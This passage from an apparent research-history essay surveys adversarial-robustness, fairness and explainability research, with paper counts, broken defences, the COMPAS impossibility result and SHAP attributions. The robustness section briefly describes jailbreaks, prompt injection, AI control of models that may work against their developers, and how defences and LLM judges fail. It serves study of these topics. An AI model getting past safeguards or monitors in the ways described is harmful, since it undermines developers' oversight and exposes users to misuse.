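The subjects of the papers have changed too. Waseda University's list for August 2026 still has papers on traffic signs, face recognition and malware, which would have fitted the field in 2018. It also has many on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Others deal with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page. Still others cover robots that take commands in ordinary language, the stored memories of AI agents, and groups of agents that work together. A few July titles are about AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its developers.

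The classifier is also least certain about these newer topics. Judging by their titles, about a quarter of the 40 August papers that scored 90% or more concern language models or systems built on them, compared with more than half of the 55 that scored below 50%. A slightly higher cut-off would therefore remove a disproportionate share of the new work and make the field look smaller and more traditional.

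Some of this change is relabelling. Jailbreaks and altered photographs both exploit the gap between a model's usual behaviour and its worst behaviour, and many of the same people study them. But a jailbreak need not be a small change to an existing input. If the label had kept its 2018 meaning, the count would probably have peaked earlier. Output has stayed steady since then partly because researchers apply the field's methods and vocabulary to each new kind of system.

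### Broken defences and a slowing benchmark

Much of the early literature proposed defences, most of which did not work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences without mathematical guarantees that ICLR had accepted that year. Seven mainly made damaging changes harder for standard attacks to find, but the changes still existed. Modified attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

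*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) then gave detailed advice on how to test a defence. A year later, Carlini and three co-authors checked whether practice had improved by choosing thirteen newer defences that looked interesting, and they broke all thirteen. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini was most worried that these defences had failed for the same reason as those in 2018. The designers of the newer defences knew about that flaw and had argued at length that their own work did not have it.

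The thirteen defences were not a random sample, so the result does not mean that every defence of the period was worthless. But later researchers kept finding similar failures. Schwinn and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for a particular defence, had bypassed more than 50 defences from leading conferences.

Carlini blamed the incentives as well as the difficulty of testing. A researcher who has spent six months on a defence gains nothing by breaking it, since conferences rarely accept negative results. Reviewers also tended to reject modest defences that worked only under stated conditions, which encouraged people to claim too much. Each of the main machine-learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to check them.

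The problem persisted in 2024. In Vienna, Carlini demonstrated a failure in a defence from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference. The model classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under the designers' own attack, its accuracy rose to about 100%, which should have been a warning, since an attack is meant to lower accuracy. Carlini changed one character in the test code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

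The best results are a fairer test of progress than bad papers, which are easy to find in any large field. In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no adjustment for each model, and the public leaderboard RobustBench began using it to rank defences. Under AutoAttack, the defence that Madry and colleagues published in 2017 classifies about 44% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The best model reached about 66% by the end of 2020, 71% in 2023 and 74% in 2024.

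The best score therefore rose by about seven percentage points a year at first and by about two a year after 2020. In his talk, Carlini called this a plateau and said the early trend would have led to around 90% by 2024. "Plateau" is slightly too strong, because the best model's failure rate still fell from 34% to 26%, but progress clearly slowed while the field published thousands of papers. Good models make almost no mistakes on the same images when there is no attacker.

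### More attacks than defences

A field can keep up its output without solving its central problem if each new system gives researchers something else to attack. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) classified the papers cited in 16 reviews from leading security venues by their main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The average ratio was 2.15 to 1 across the 15 of 21 other surveys that allowed one to be calculated.

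The ratio of attack papers to defence papers varies by venue. In security venues, attacks outnumbered defences by 189 to 90, while in AI venues the numbers were nearly equal, at 332 and 297. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more defences than attacks. The large computer-vision conferences had far more attacks, with 4.6 per defence at CVPR and 17 at ECCV.

Zhang attributes much of the imbalance to different standards of proof. An attack paper needs to show only one convincing failure, while a defence paper has to show that a method holds up against many attacks without making the model slow or inaccurate. Each new model or product also gives attackers another target. Companies may add to the imbalance by keeping their defences secret, in which case published papers understate how much defensive work exists.

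A different choice of 16 reviews could have given a different overall ratio, because a review's topic affects what it cites. One review of black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see inside the model, cited 34 attacks for every defence, while reviews of particular defences leaned towards citing defences. The contrast between venues is somewhat more informative because it appears across several conferences of each kind, but the papers compared also come from the same reference lists.

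Zhang's yearly counts are unreliable for dating the end of the wave. The numbers of attack and defence papers both appear to fall after 2022, and the gap between them narrows. But reviews take time to write and publish, so recent papers have had less chance to be cited, and Zhang thinks the fall is more likely a sampling artefact than a real slowdown. Carlini's list supports this view, since it grew faster than ever in 2024 and 2025.

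### A warning to alignment researchers

In his Vienna talk, Carlini presented his own field as a warning to people who work on alignment. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request, but users find other ways of asking that still work. The model looks aligned in ordinary use but fails in the worst case, as image classifiers do. After more than 9,000 papers, Carlini said, researchers still could not reliably stop a model from confusing a cat with guacamole, though any five-year-old can tell them apart.

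Carlini thought alignment researchers had a harder job than researchers working on image classifiers. An image classifier is right or wrong, but nobody has a formula for whether a text gives useful instructions for making a bomb. Researchers can search for a damaging change to an image by adjusting its colours gradually, but they can't adjust text this way because it consists of separate words. Carlini said he could test an image defence in two days, but he did not think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

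When someone asked whether text might be easier to defend because there are fewer possible inputs, he agreed that it might, but he worried that people would not be able to tell if they had succeeded. He advised alignment researchers to choose problems they could solve without also solving adversarial examples.

Carlini also argued that studying attackers is useful even for people who worry only about accidents. If a determined attacker cannot make a model misbehave, it is very unlikely to misbehave by chance. But a model that a skilled attacker can break may still behave well for almost every ordinary user, so a decade of failed defences does not show that accidental failures are common. Those failed defences are most relevant where something is searching for the model's weaknesses, whether that is a malicious user or a training process that rewards high scores.

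*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper, extends the argument to large language models (LLMs). Carlini is a co-author, so the paper is not independent support for his view. It compares older research on classifiers with six current topics, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. It argues that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

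Unlearning illustrates the change. It originally meant removing the influence of one training example, and success was defined exactly, as producing a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen the example. Exact solutions existed for small models. Researchers now want to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge about biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. No list of training examples corresponds to that goal, and a model may retain knowledge that tests don't reveal.

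Evaluation has become circular in places. Since "harmful" has no formal definition, researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence that uses a filter similar to that judge could score almost perfectly while missing every successful attack the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so one group may be unable to repeat another's test a few months later.

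The paper appeared at a 2026 conference, but an earlier version was circulating in early 2025, and some of its evidence is older. For example, it relies on a 2024 study to argue that people are better than automated methods at finding jailbreaks. Waseda's list for the summer of 2026 contains several papers on training models to attack other models, so that gap may have narrowed. Better automated attacks would also make defences easier to test, which would weaken one of the paper's main arguments.

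Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis but put more emphasis on remedies. Current tests don't separate whether a model has the right goals from whether it keeps to them under attack. For instance, some benchmarks count copying protected text as a security failure even when the developer never trained the model to avoid it, so the model would lose points even if no attack had changed its behaviour.

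Schwinn and colleagues propose studying smaller problems with clear answers. For example, a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, and they wouldn't have to judge whether the output was harmful. Schwinn and colleagues also want shared leaderboards, fixed versions of commercial models for research, and more work on models that anyone can download. They expect fewer outside researchers to check defences for language models than did so for image classifiers, because the experiments cost much more.

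Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge an obvious weakness in this approach. Image researchers had a clear, measurable problem, but some of the defences that did well on it failed against simple colour changes or unusual weather. A model could likewise become excellent at guarding a key and remain easy to misuse in other ways. Rando and colleagues also favour well-defined problems for scientific work, but they see value in demonstrating real vulnerabilities even when nobody can measure the harm exactly.

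### The case for progress

The record since 2020 looks better if perfect robustness was never possible. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on model size and on the amount and quality of training data. They trained the model that reached 74% by using computing power more efficiently. Their equations predict that with further scaling, robustness would rise slowly and then level off at around 90%.

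Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of the permitted changes had altered an image so much that its original subject was no longer clear. The realistic gap is therefore about 16 percentage points rather than 26. This makes the field's progress look better, but scaling may still not close the gap, because the researchers considered the computing power needed to approach the limit impractical.

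Certified defences avoid the cycle of claims and broken claims, because nobody can break a correct proof within its stated limits. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ, that the top class wins with probability at least p_A, and that every other class has probability at most p_B. The answer then cannot change if the total change to the image is smaller than

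R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. R is a straight-line distance, combining the changes to all the colour values. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it is about 0.64 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes the image harder to recognise.

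These guarantees are real progress, and none of the defences that failed in 2018 and 2020 offered an equivalent. But the method has to classify many noisy copies of an image to certify it, and the guarantee covers only small changes of a specified kind. Schwinn and colleagues add that certificates usually prove much less robustness than attacks suggest a model has, and that the size of language models makes this gap harder to close.

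Testing has also improved. Of the thirteen defences that Carlini and his co-authors broke in 2020, ten came from papers that had at least tried an adaptive attack, which Carlini called a big improvement on earlier practice. Leaderboards went further by running the same attacks on every model and excluding designs that were hard to test. The slowdown on CIFAR-10 is partly a result of better testing, since without it researchers could have kept reporting higher scores that didn't reflect real robustness.

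Language models may also allow defences that image classifiers did not. A second model can check the output for something like a bomb recipe, which is unacceptable whatever the user typed. An image classifier's output can't be checked alone in this way, because a label such as "guacamole" is wrong only for certain pictures. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that screen both requests and answers, which cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that reasoning models generally became harder to attack when they spent longer on a problem, with important exceptions.

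Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case and warn that complicated safeguards are difficult for outsiders to test. Their objection is fair if the goal is a guarantee. Practical security usually has the more modest aim of making attacks not worth attempting. By that standard, a filter that stops most attacks is useful even if an expert can still get past it. How useful it is depends on the harm a single success could cause, so biological weapons may require a stronger filter than offensive jokes do.

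## Fairness: an earlier wave that ended and a later one that has not

Unlike adversarial robustness researchers, who agreed early on their goal, fairness researchers have never agreed on theirs. Their field had also been through one wave before machine-learning researchers took it up. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, describe a surge of research on whether educational and employment tests were fair. It began around 1966, anticipated many of the definitions that machine-learning researchers use today, and largely stopped after 1976.

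### Fairness in tests, 1966 to 1976

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited racial discrimination by employers and by universities that received federal money. College-admission and hiring tests immediately came under scrutiny, and researchers began looking for ways to measure whether a test discriminated.

In 1966 Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed checking a test for bias by comparing the grades it predicted with the grades students later earned. If a single prediction formula consistently gave a group grades that were too high or too low, she called the test biased for that group, and particularly likely to be unfair if the predictions were too low. She checked the SAT, a college-admission test, at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of such bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went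 on to receive. That does not prove the test was fair, since the grades may have been biased too.

Cleary's approach has a weakness when two groups would succeed at different rates. One formula can fit both groups equally well, yet mistakes such as rejecting a capable applicant may be more common in one of them. In 1971 Robert Thorndike therefore proposed judging fairness by selection instead of prediction, so that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, is the same in every group. If a college admits 30 students from a group in which 60 would do well, it should admit 10 from a group in which 20 would.

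Other researchers of the period wrote down definitions that machine-learning researchers arrived at again some 40 years later:

| What a fair test requires | Test research | Machine-learning name |
|---|---|---|
| People with equal chances of success have equal chances of selection | Guion, 1966 | A special case of individual fairness |
| Scores do not correlate with group membership | Darlington, 1971 | A looser form of demographic parity |
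| The test selects the same share of capable people in each group | Cole, 1973 | Equality of opportunity |
| The same share of selected people succeed in each group | Linn, 1973 | Predictive parity |
| The test selects the same share of capable people and rejects the same share of others | Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Equalised odds |

Richard Darlington showed in 1971 that such definitions conflict by expressing four of them as the correlation a fair test should have between group membership and test scores. Let a be the correlation between group membership and later performance, and v the correlation between test scores and later performance. Under simplifying assumptions, Cleary's definition requires a correlation of a/v, Thorndike's requires a, and a third, which lets group membership affect scores only through performance, requires a·v. The fourth requires no correlation. If a is 0.2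 and v is 0.5, the required correlations are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so a test that is fair by one definition is unfair by the other three. Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly (v = 1) or performance does not correlate with group membership (a = 0).

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness. Research on formal definitions of fairness seems to have stopped immediately afterwards, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell. Researchers could show mathematically that the definitions conflicted but not which one to prefer, and several of them concluded that the choice depended on values. Novick and Petersen argued that the formulas obscured the real problem of finding a rational basis for compensating disadvantaged people. Nancy Cole, who had proposed one of the definitions, later called the results "ultimately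 disappointing".

Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the work had drifted from the practical needs of law and politics. They don't count papers, so the evidence for a sudden halt is their reading of the literature and the recollections of participants such as Cole. But people who had built the field would be unlikely to describe it as a failure if it were still thriving.

In 1981, without public debate, the US Employment Service began ranking job applicants' test scores only against those of others in their own ethnic group. This practical attempt at group fairness, known as race-norming, was highly controversial by the mid-1980s, and Congress banned it in 1991.

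A narrower idea, differential item functioning, is still a standard tool. Janice Scheuneman introduced this check on individual test questions in 1979. A question passes if people of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, regardless of group. Test designers usually estimate ability from the total score, and they can rewrite or drop a question that fails. The method avoids the dispute over how to use a test fairly, but if every question disadvantages a group to the same degree, it will miss the problem because the total score has the same bias.

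### COMPAS and the impossibility result

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same conflict in 2016 over COMPAS, a criminal risk score. Its critics and its seller both described the data accurately but used different measures of fairness. ProPublica had criticised the score for raising false alarms far more often about Black defendants than about white ones, and wanted those rates to be equal. Northpointe, which sold the score, replied that it satisfied predictive parity, since about the same proportion of Black and white defendants labelled high-risk went on to reoffend.

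Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) soon proved that this kind of conflict is usually unavoidable. Chouldechova's version is the easier one to follow. It concerns a score that either flags a person as high-risk or does not, and it uses four quantities for each group:

- The base rate p is the share of the group who reoffend.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
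- The catch rate is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags.

In a group of N people, the score correctly flags p · N · (catch rate) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision false alarms, and there are (1 − p) · N people who do not reoffend. Therefore

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) · (1 − precision)/precision · catch rate.

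If two groups have the same precision and the same catch rate but different base rates, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false-alarm rate.

Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and that 500 people in A and 200 in B will reoffend. The table shows what happens when a court insists on equality in any two of the three measures:

| Equal for both groups | Group | People flagged | Precision | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
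|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and catch rate | A | 500 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| | B | 200 | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Catch rate and false-alarm rate | A | 500 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| | B | 320 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Precision and false-alarm rate | A | 125 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| | B | 200 | 80% | 80% | 5% |

In the first case, a harmless member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of group B. The court can remove that gap by flagging another 120 harmless people in B, but then 80% of the people flagged in A would reoffend, compared with 50% in B. It can instead flag far fewer people in A, but then it misses 400 of that group's 500 reoffenders. The two groups can have the same rate of wrongly flagged people, the same rate of missed reoffenders and the same rate of reoffending among those flagged only if their base rates are equal, the flags are never wrong, or no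 reoffender is ever flagged.

The theorem is about exact equality, and groups with similar base rates can come close to satisfying all three conditions, so people who sometimes take it to mean that fairness is impossible go too far. It also doesn't determine which mistakes matter most. A court deciding whom to jail before trial might reasonably care more about false alarms than a charity would when deciding whom to offer help.

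The theorem also takes the outcome data as given. The COMPAS data recorded new arrests rather than new crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the recorded base rates will differ by more than the true ones, and a score can satisfy a fairness definition while repeating the police's bias. Thorndike had similarly objected in 1971 to treating later performance as a perfect measure of merit.

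Formal work in test research lasted only about five years after Darlington's proof, but the new proofs in machine learning seem to have attracted more people. By 2018 there were so many definitions that Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) catalogued them in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complaining of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". Even Hutchinson and Mitchell's careful history uses one technical name for equalised odds in its text and the opposite name in a table.

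### A steady rise and a sudden jump

Reviews of the literature agree roughly on when the machine-learning wave began. *Exposing Algorithmic Discrimination and Its Consequences in Modern Society* (2023) covers 97 papers on cases of discrimination by algorithms. The earliest is from 2009, and the number rose gradually from 2013 and substantially in 2018. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) reviews 1,570 papers from computer science and law. Papers on criminal risk scores multiplied after ProPublica's report. Research interest in hiring grew after 2018, when news broke that Amazon had abandoned a recruitment tool that preferred men.

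Stanford's AI Index gives a yearly series for fairness and bias:

| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 98 | 150 | 169 | 212 | 408 | 462 |

The count grew about eightfold in six years, but almost half of the increase came in 2024. Growth of 30% that year would have added about 64 papers to the previous 212, only a third of the actual rise.

According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, fairness papers rose from 36 to 100 at AAAI, from 46 to 83 at NeurIPS, and from 32 to 94 at ICML and ICLR together. At the two specialised conferences, FAccT and AIES, they rose only from 98 to 131. General conferences therefore accounted for more than four-fifths of the increase, which suggests that the topic had spread beyond the established fairness community.

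The keyword method could have exaggerated the jump. The Stanford HAI list includes "discrimination", which in machine learning often just means telling two classes apart. Lenders and Oloo dropped "bias" from their search for a similar reason, because it also has a purely mathematical meaning and returned too many irrelevant papers. But the AI Index also screens the papers that its keywords find, which should have removed most stray matches. A general loosening of the method would also have raised the counts for privacy and transparency, but the same search found fewer papers on each in 2024 than in 2023. The screening may still have become more lenient about fairness in particular.

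Language models are a more convincing explanation. Many of the studies that ChatGPT prompted would have reached conferences in 2024. The index's security-and-safety category, which also covers how chatbots behave, nearly doubled that year. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, sorted 692 fairness papers by hand and assigned 151 to language models and language processing. They report that this category and general work on fairness drove the growth after 2022.

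The yearly totals fit less well. Shrestha and colleagues found 53 papers from 2021, 145 from 2023, 154 from 2024 and 156 from 2025. In their data, the surge was over by 2023, and the total grew just 6% in 2024. But their collection is a fairly small sample, since FAccT alone accepted more papers in 2025 than they found for the whole year. They also found some papers by following citations, which favours older work. The AI Index is better evidence for what happened at the large conferences. Interest in fairness probably did grow sharply there in 2024, mainly because of language models, though perhaps by less than the near-doubling suggests.

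FAccT's own figures show steady growth with no such jump. The programme chairs' reviews, FAccT (2025) and FAccT (2026), give the following numbers:

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 725 | About 175 | 24.1% |
| 2025 | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33.0% |

FAccT accepted 49% more papers in 2026 than in 2025, but submissions rose by only 21%. At the 2025 acceptance rate, it would have accepted about 264 papers, so more than half of the 107 extra papers came from the higher rate. In 2026, FAccT let authors revise promising papers for the first time. It accepted 109 papers outright and invited 304 revisions, of which it accepted 216. Part of the rise in published papers therefore reflects this change in procedure rather than growth in research.

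FAccT is also an imperfect measure of fairness research because it has deliberately widened its scope to what its organisers call the "big tent". Recent programmes include papers on law, power and how people experience AI systems. In 2024, the AI Index counted 83 FAccT papers as fairness papers, slightly less than half of those accepted. A rise in papers does not necessarily mean that more people have time to read them. The number of reviewers fell from almost 700 in 2025 to 640 in 2026, even though the organisers required authors to sign up to review.

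How far the newer wave has outlasted the older one depends partly on what we count. The search for formal definitions of fair selection stopped in 1976, but work on biased test questions continued. The counts of machine-learning fairness research include everything from theorems to interviews. If we counted only papers that propose new formal definitions, we might find that the recent wave has peaked too.

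### What the research changed

Some of the clearest results came from audits, in which outsiders test a system that is already in use. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' software for identifying gender from a photograph. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. A follow-up the next year found that all three companies had released new versions with much smaller gaps between groups. Few papers in any of the four waves are known to have affected products so directly.

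Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit. The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, but does not measure how many of them would do the job well. The city thus chose one definition of fairness, although researchers had been unable to agree on one. In a 2025 survey of businesses reported by Stanford HAI, 60% said the EU's data-protection law influenced their decisions on responsible AI, and 43% said the EU's AI Act did. Both laws cover more than fairness, so these figures are upper limits on the influence of their fairness provisions.

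Engineers have also adopted some of the methods. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), an interview study of fairness researchers, describes how they packaged metrics and methods for reducing bias into software toolkits. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey, treats unfair behaviour as a software bug. An engineer might, for instance, change only the applicant's sex on a loan application and check whether the decision changes. Each definition of fairness can require a different rule for passing a program, so engineers face the old dispute over definitions when they design tests. According to *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), the first papers to use the term "software fairness" appeared around 2017, and output has since grown significantly. Much of this work appears in software-engineering venues, which the AI Index does not count.

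The *2022 AI Index Report* added a chapter on technical AI ethics, which included the metrics researchers use for fairness and bias (Ngo, 2022). Among surveyed organisations, however, the share that considered equity and fairness a relevant AI risk fell from 34% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, while the share concerned about inaccurate output rose from 60% to 74%.

### What critics say the research missed

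A common complaint is that researchers kept testing new methods on the same few datasets. Lenders and Oloo note that in many papers, researchers test a new way to reduce bias on the COMPAS data without considering how courts work, and they did not count such papers as research on criminal justice. Researchers also often used US census records from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues showed that conclusions drawn from these records could depend on that arbitrary income threshold, and they built replacement datasets from newer census surveys.

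The usual defence is that a shared dataset lets researchers compare methods, and that a general method can help in many settings. This is fair for early work, but some problems are visible only in a particular setting. Lenders and Oloo cite a hiring study in which the result could change depending on whether a tool received a CV as plain text or as a PDF, which no experiment on the COMPAS data would have revealed. Researchers have partly responded to the criticism. Of the papers from 2016, 12% dealt with a specific area of use, compared with 28% of those from 2023.

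A deeper objection is that formal measures can become detached from harm. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* warns that metrics can encourage the belief that only what they capture counts as unfair. Equal numbers can also mislead, as in the last case of the two-group example, where the score has the same precision and false-alarm rate for both groups only because it has become much worse at finding reoffenders in group A. If the flags led to treatment instead of detention, hundreds of people in A would miss out on help. A metric also cannot show whether anyone should use the score at all.

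Supporters can reply that many harms would be much harder to prove without metrics. *Gender Shades* and ProPublica's case against COMPAS both compared error rates, and both were persuasive because they applied a simple measure to a real system that affected people. The objection is therefore strongest against papers that improve a metric on an old dataset without connecting it to any decision.

In the same interview study, one early contributor to fairness research complained that once a few papers attract hype, many people join in and "aim to publish rather than to do something useful". That is one person's opinion, but it closely matches how language-processing researchers described bandwagons to Gururaja and colleagues.

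Shrestha and colleagues object that the research comes from too few places. In their sample, 48.7% of all papers and 58.3% of those on general fairness had first authors in the United States. The concentration matters most in general work because people apply its definitions and tests to medicine, hiring and language models elsewhere. Those definitions may not suit other cultures. For example, a hiring tool that treats eye contact as a sign of confidence may work for many Western applicants but penalise Japanese ones, who may consider eye contact disrespectful.

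The concern is reasonable, but the study measures who writes the papers, not whether their methods fail in other countries. It may also exaggerate the concentration, because it searched large international databases and FAccT's proceedings, so work in local journals and other languages was less likely to be included.

### Political changes since 2025

Fairness research is unusually exposed to American politics because so many of its authors are in the United States. In early 2025 the new administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. In February the United States declined to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, which Stanford HAI links to a more deregulatory, "innovation-first" approach. These decisions made federal policy less sympathetic to fairness research, but neither directly cut research funding.

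The publication record does not yet show a clear effect of the change of policy. In the AI Index, the number of American responsible-AI papers halved between 2024 and 2025, but the index's national figures are too doubtful to be evidence of a response. Its count of fairness papers from all countries rose by 13% over the same period. FAccT received a record number of submissions in January 2026, a year after the change of government.

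Research responds slowly to changes in funding, however. A grant usually lasts several years, and its last papers may appear a year or more after it ends. A doctoral student who began working on fairness in 2023 will probably finish the thesis even if nobody is hiring in the field by then. Any large funding cuts made in 2025 would therefore show up mainly in paper counts from 2027 onwards, which AI-assisted writing will make harder to interpret.

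### Was fairness part of AI safety?

Researchers have long disagreed on whether fairness is part of AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, was an early attempt to set a technical agenda for the field. It focused on accidents, such as a cleaning robot that breaks a vase because nobody told it not to, and mentioned fairness only briefly as a related problem.

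Some fairness researchers wanted the distance too. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell (a co-author of the history of test fairness) replied that the letter focused on hypothetical future risks and ignored harm that companies were already causing. On this view, presenting fairness as part of a larger safety project would make it a lower priority.

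Others group fairness and ethics with safety. The AI Index treats fairness, security and safety as parts of responsible AI, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI includes both safety and ethics in its name. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety to see how much they overlapped. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and already observable harm, while the safety papers dealt mainly with anticipated risks from more capable systems. Both groups addressed transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

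The comparison probably overstates the divide. The ethics papers were everything FAccT and AIES had published. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and other individual researchers. They also left out safety papers about a single application, such as electricity grids, but did not filter the ethics papers this way. The exclusion removed some of the safety work closest to everyday harm, so it is unsurprising that the remaining safety papers looked further into the future.

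Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer that fairness and alignment researchers work together on shared problems rather than divide the work. They worry that otherwise neither group will handle problems that involve both fields. For example, a chatbot trained on human ratings that come mostly from one country or social group may follow its training perfectly and still serve everyone else badly. By the standard definitions in their fields, an alignment researcher could call that a success and a fairness researcher could call it a failure.

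## Explainability: a plateau and a revival under another name

A fairness audit can show that a model makes more mistakes about one group than another, but it usually cannot show why. Explainability researchers set out to supply the reasons. A rejected borrower wants to know what to change, a doctor has to decide whether to believe a diagnosis, and a developer wants to find faults in the model. Most early methods gave all three the same kind of score, which measured how much each input had contributed to the output.

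### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Researchers call this feature attribution. For an image classifier, the result is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. Many saliency methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. For tables of data, the best-known method besides LIME is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula for dividing the winnings of a game among players who contributed unequally.

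Suppose that a bank's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default on a loan. The average estimate is 10%, but for one applicant, who has a low income and has missed a payment, it is 60%. SHAP divides the 50-point difference between the two facts. To do so, it needs to know what the model would estimate if it had only some of the information. It fills in each missing input with values from other applicants and averages the results:

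| What the model knows about her | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Low income | 20% |
| Missed payment | 30% |
| Both | 60% |

If the model receives her income first, her income adds 10 points and the missed payment then adds 40. In the opposite order, the missed payment adds 20 and her income adds 30. SHAP averages the two orders, so income gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points and the missed payment gets (40 + 20)/2 = 30.

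For a set N of n inputs, the score of input i is

φ_i = Σ_(S ⊆ N∖{i}) [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where v(S) is the average estimate when the model knows only the inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets to consider, so software usually approximates the answer, although a fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees.

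Shapley proved that no other division meets a few reasonable conditions, including that the scores add up to the total and that an input with no effect gets zero. That gave SHAP a firmer theoretical basis than LIME. But the conditions do not determine whom to compare the applicant with. If the bank compares her only with people who have also missed a payment, and their incomes are typical, the scores start from an average estimate of 30%. Income now gets all 30 of the remaining points and the missed payment gets none, although the model and the applicant have not changed. Both sets of scores are correct, but a borrower who sees only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion about what hurt her application.

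### Military funding, European law and regulated industries

DARPA announced its explainable AI programme in 2016 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. It funded eleven teams to build systems that could explain themselves and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. DARPA wanted soldiers and analysts to know when to rely on a system and when to overrule it.

European law created demand for explainability before it was clear what the law required. The EU adopted its data-protection law, the GDPR, in 2016 and began applying it in 2018. For some fully automated decisions, it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that the law would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied a year later that a right to an explanation of a particular decision appeared only in the law's non-binding preamble.

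The EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that an Austrian woman, whom a phone company had refused a contract because of an automated credit check, was entitled to an intelligible account of how the credit agency had used her data. The court said a mathematical formula would not be enough, but suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, which is different from a list of SHAP scores, so much of the research that the law encouraged may not produce the kind of explanation it requires.

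In finance, American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, which made them wary of models they could not explain. *Explainable artificial intelligence in finance* (2026), a study of 90 articles, covers credit scoring, risk assessment and market prediction. In medicine, the demand for explanations comes partly from reporting standards. According to *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, the TRIPOD+AI guideline for prediction models requires a transparent explanation.

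Businesses in general seem less concerned. In the survey that Stanford HAI reports, the share of organisations that considered explainability a relevant AI risk fell from 40% in 2024 to 36% in 2025, and the share that were doing something about it fell from 26% to 23%.

### A plateau at conferences and a boom in journals

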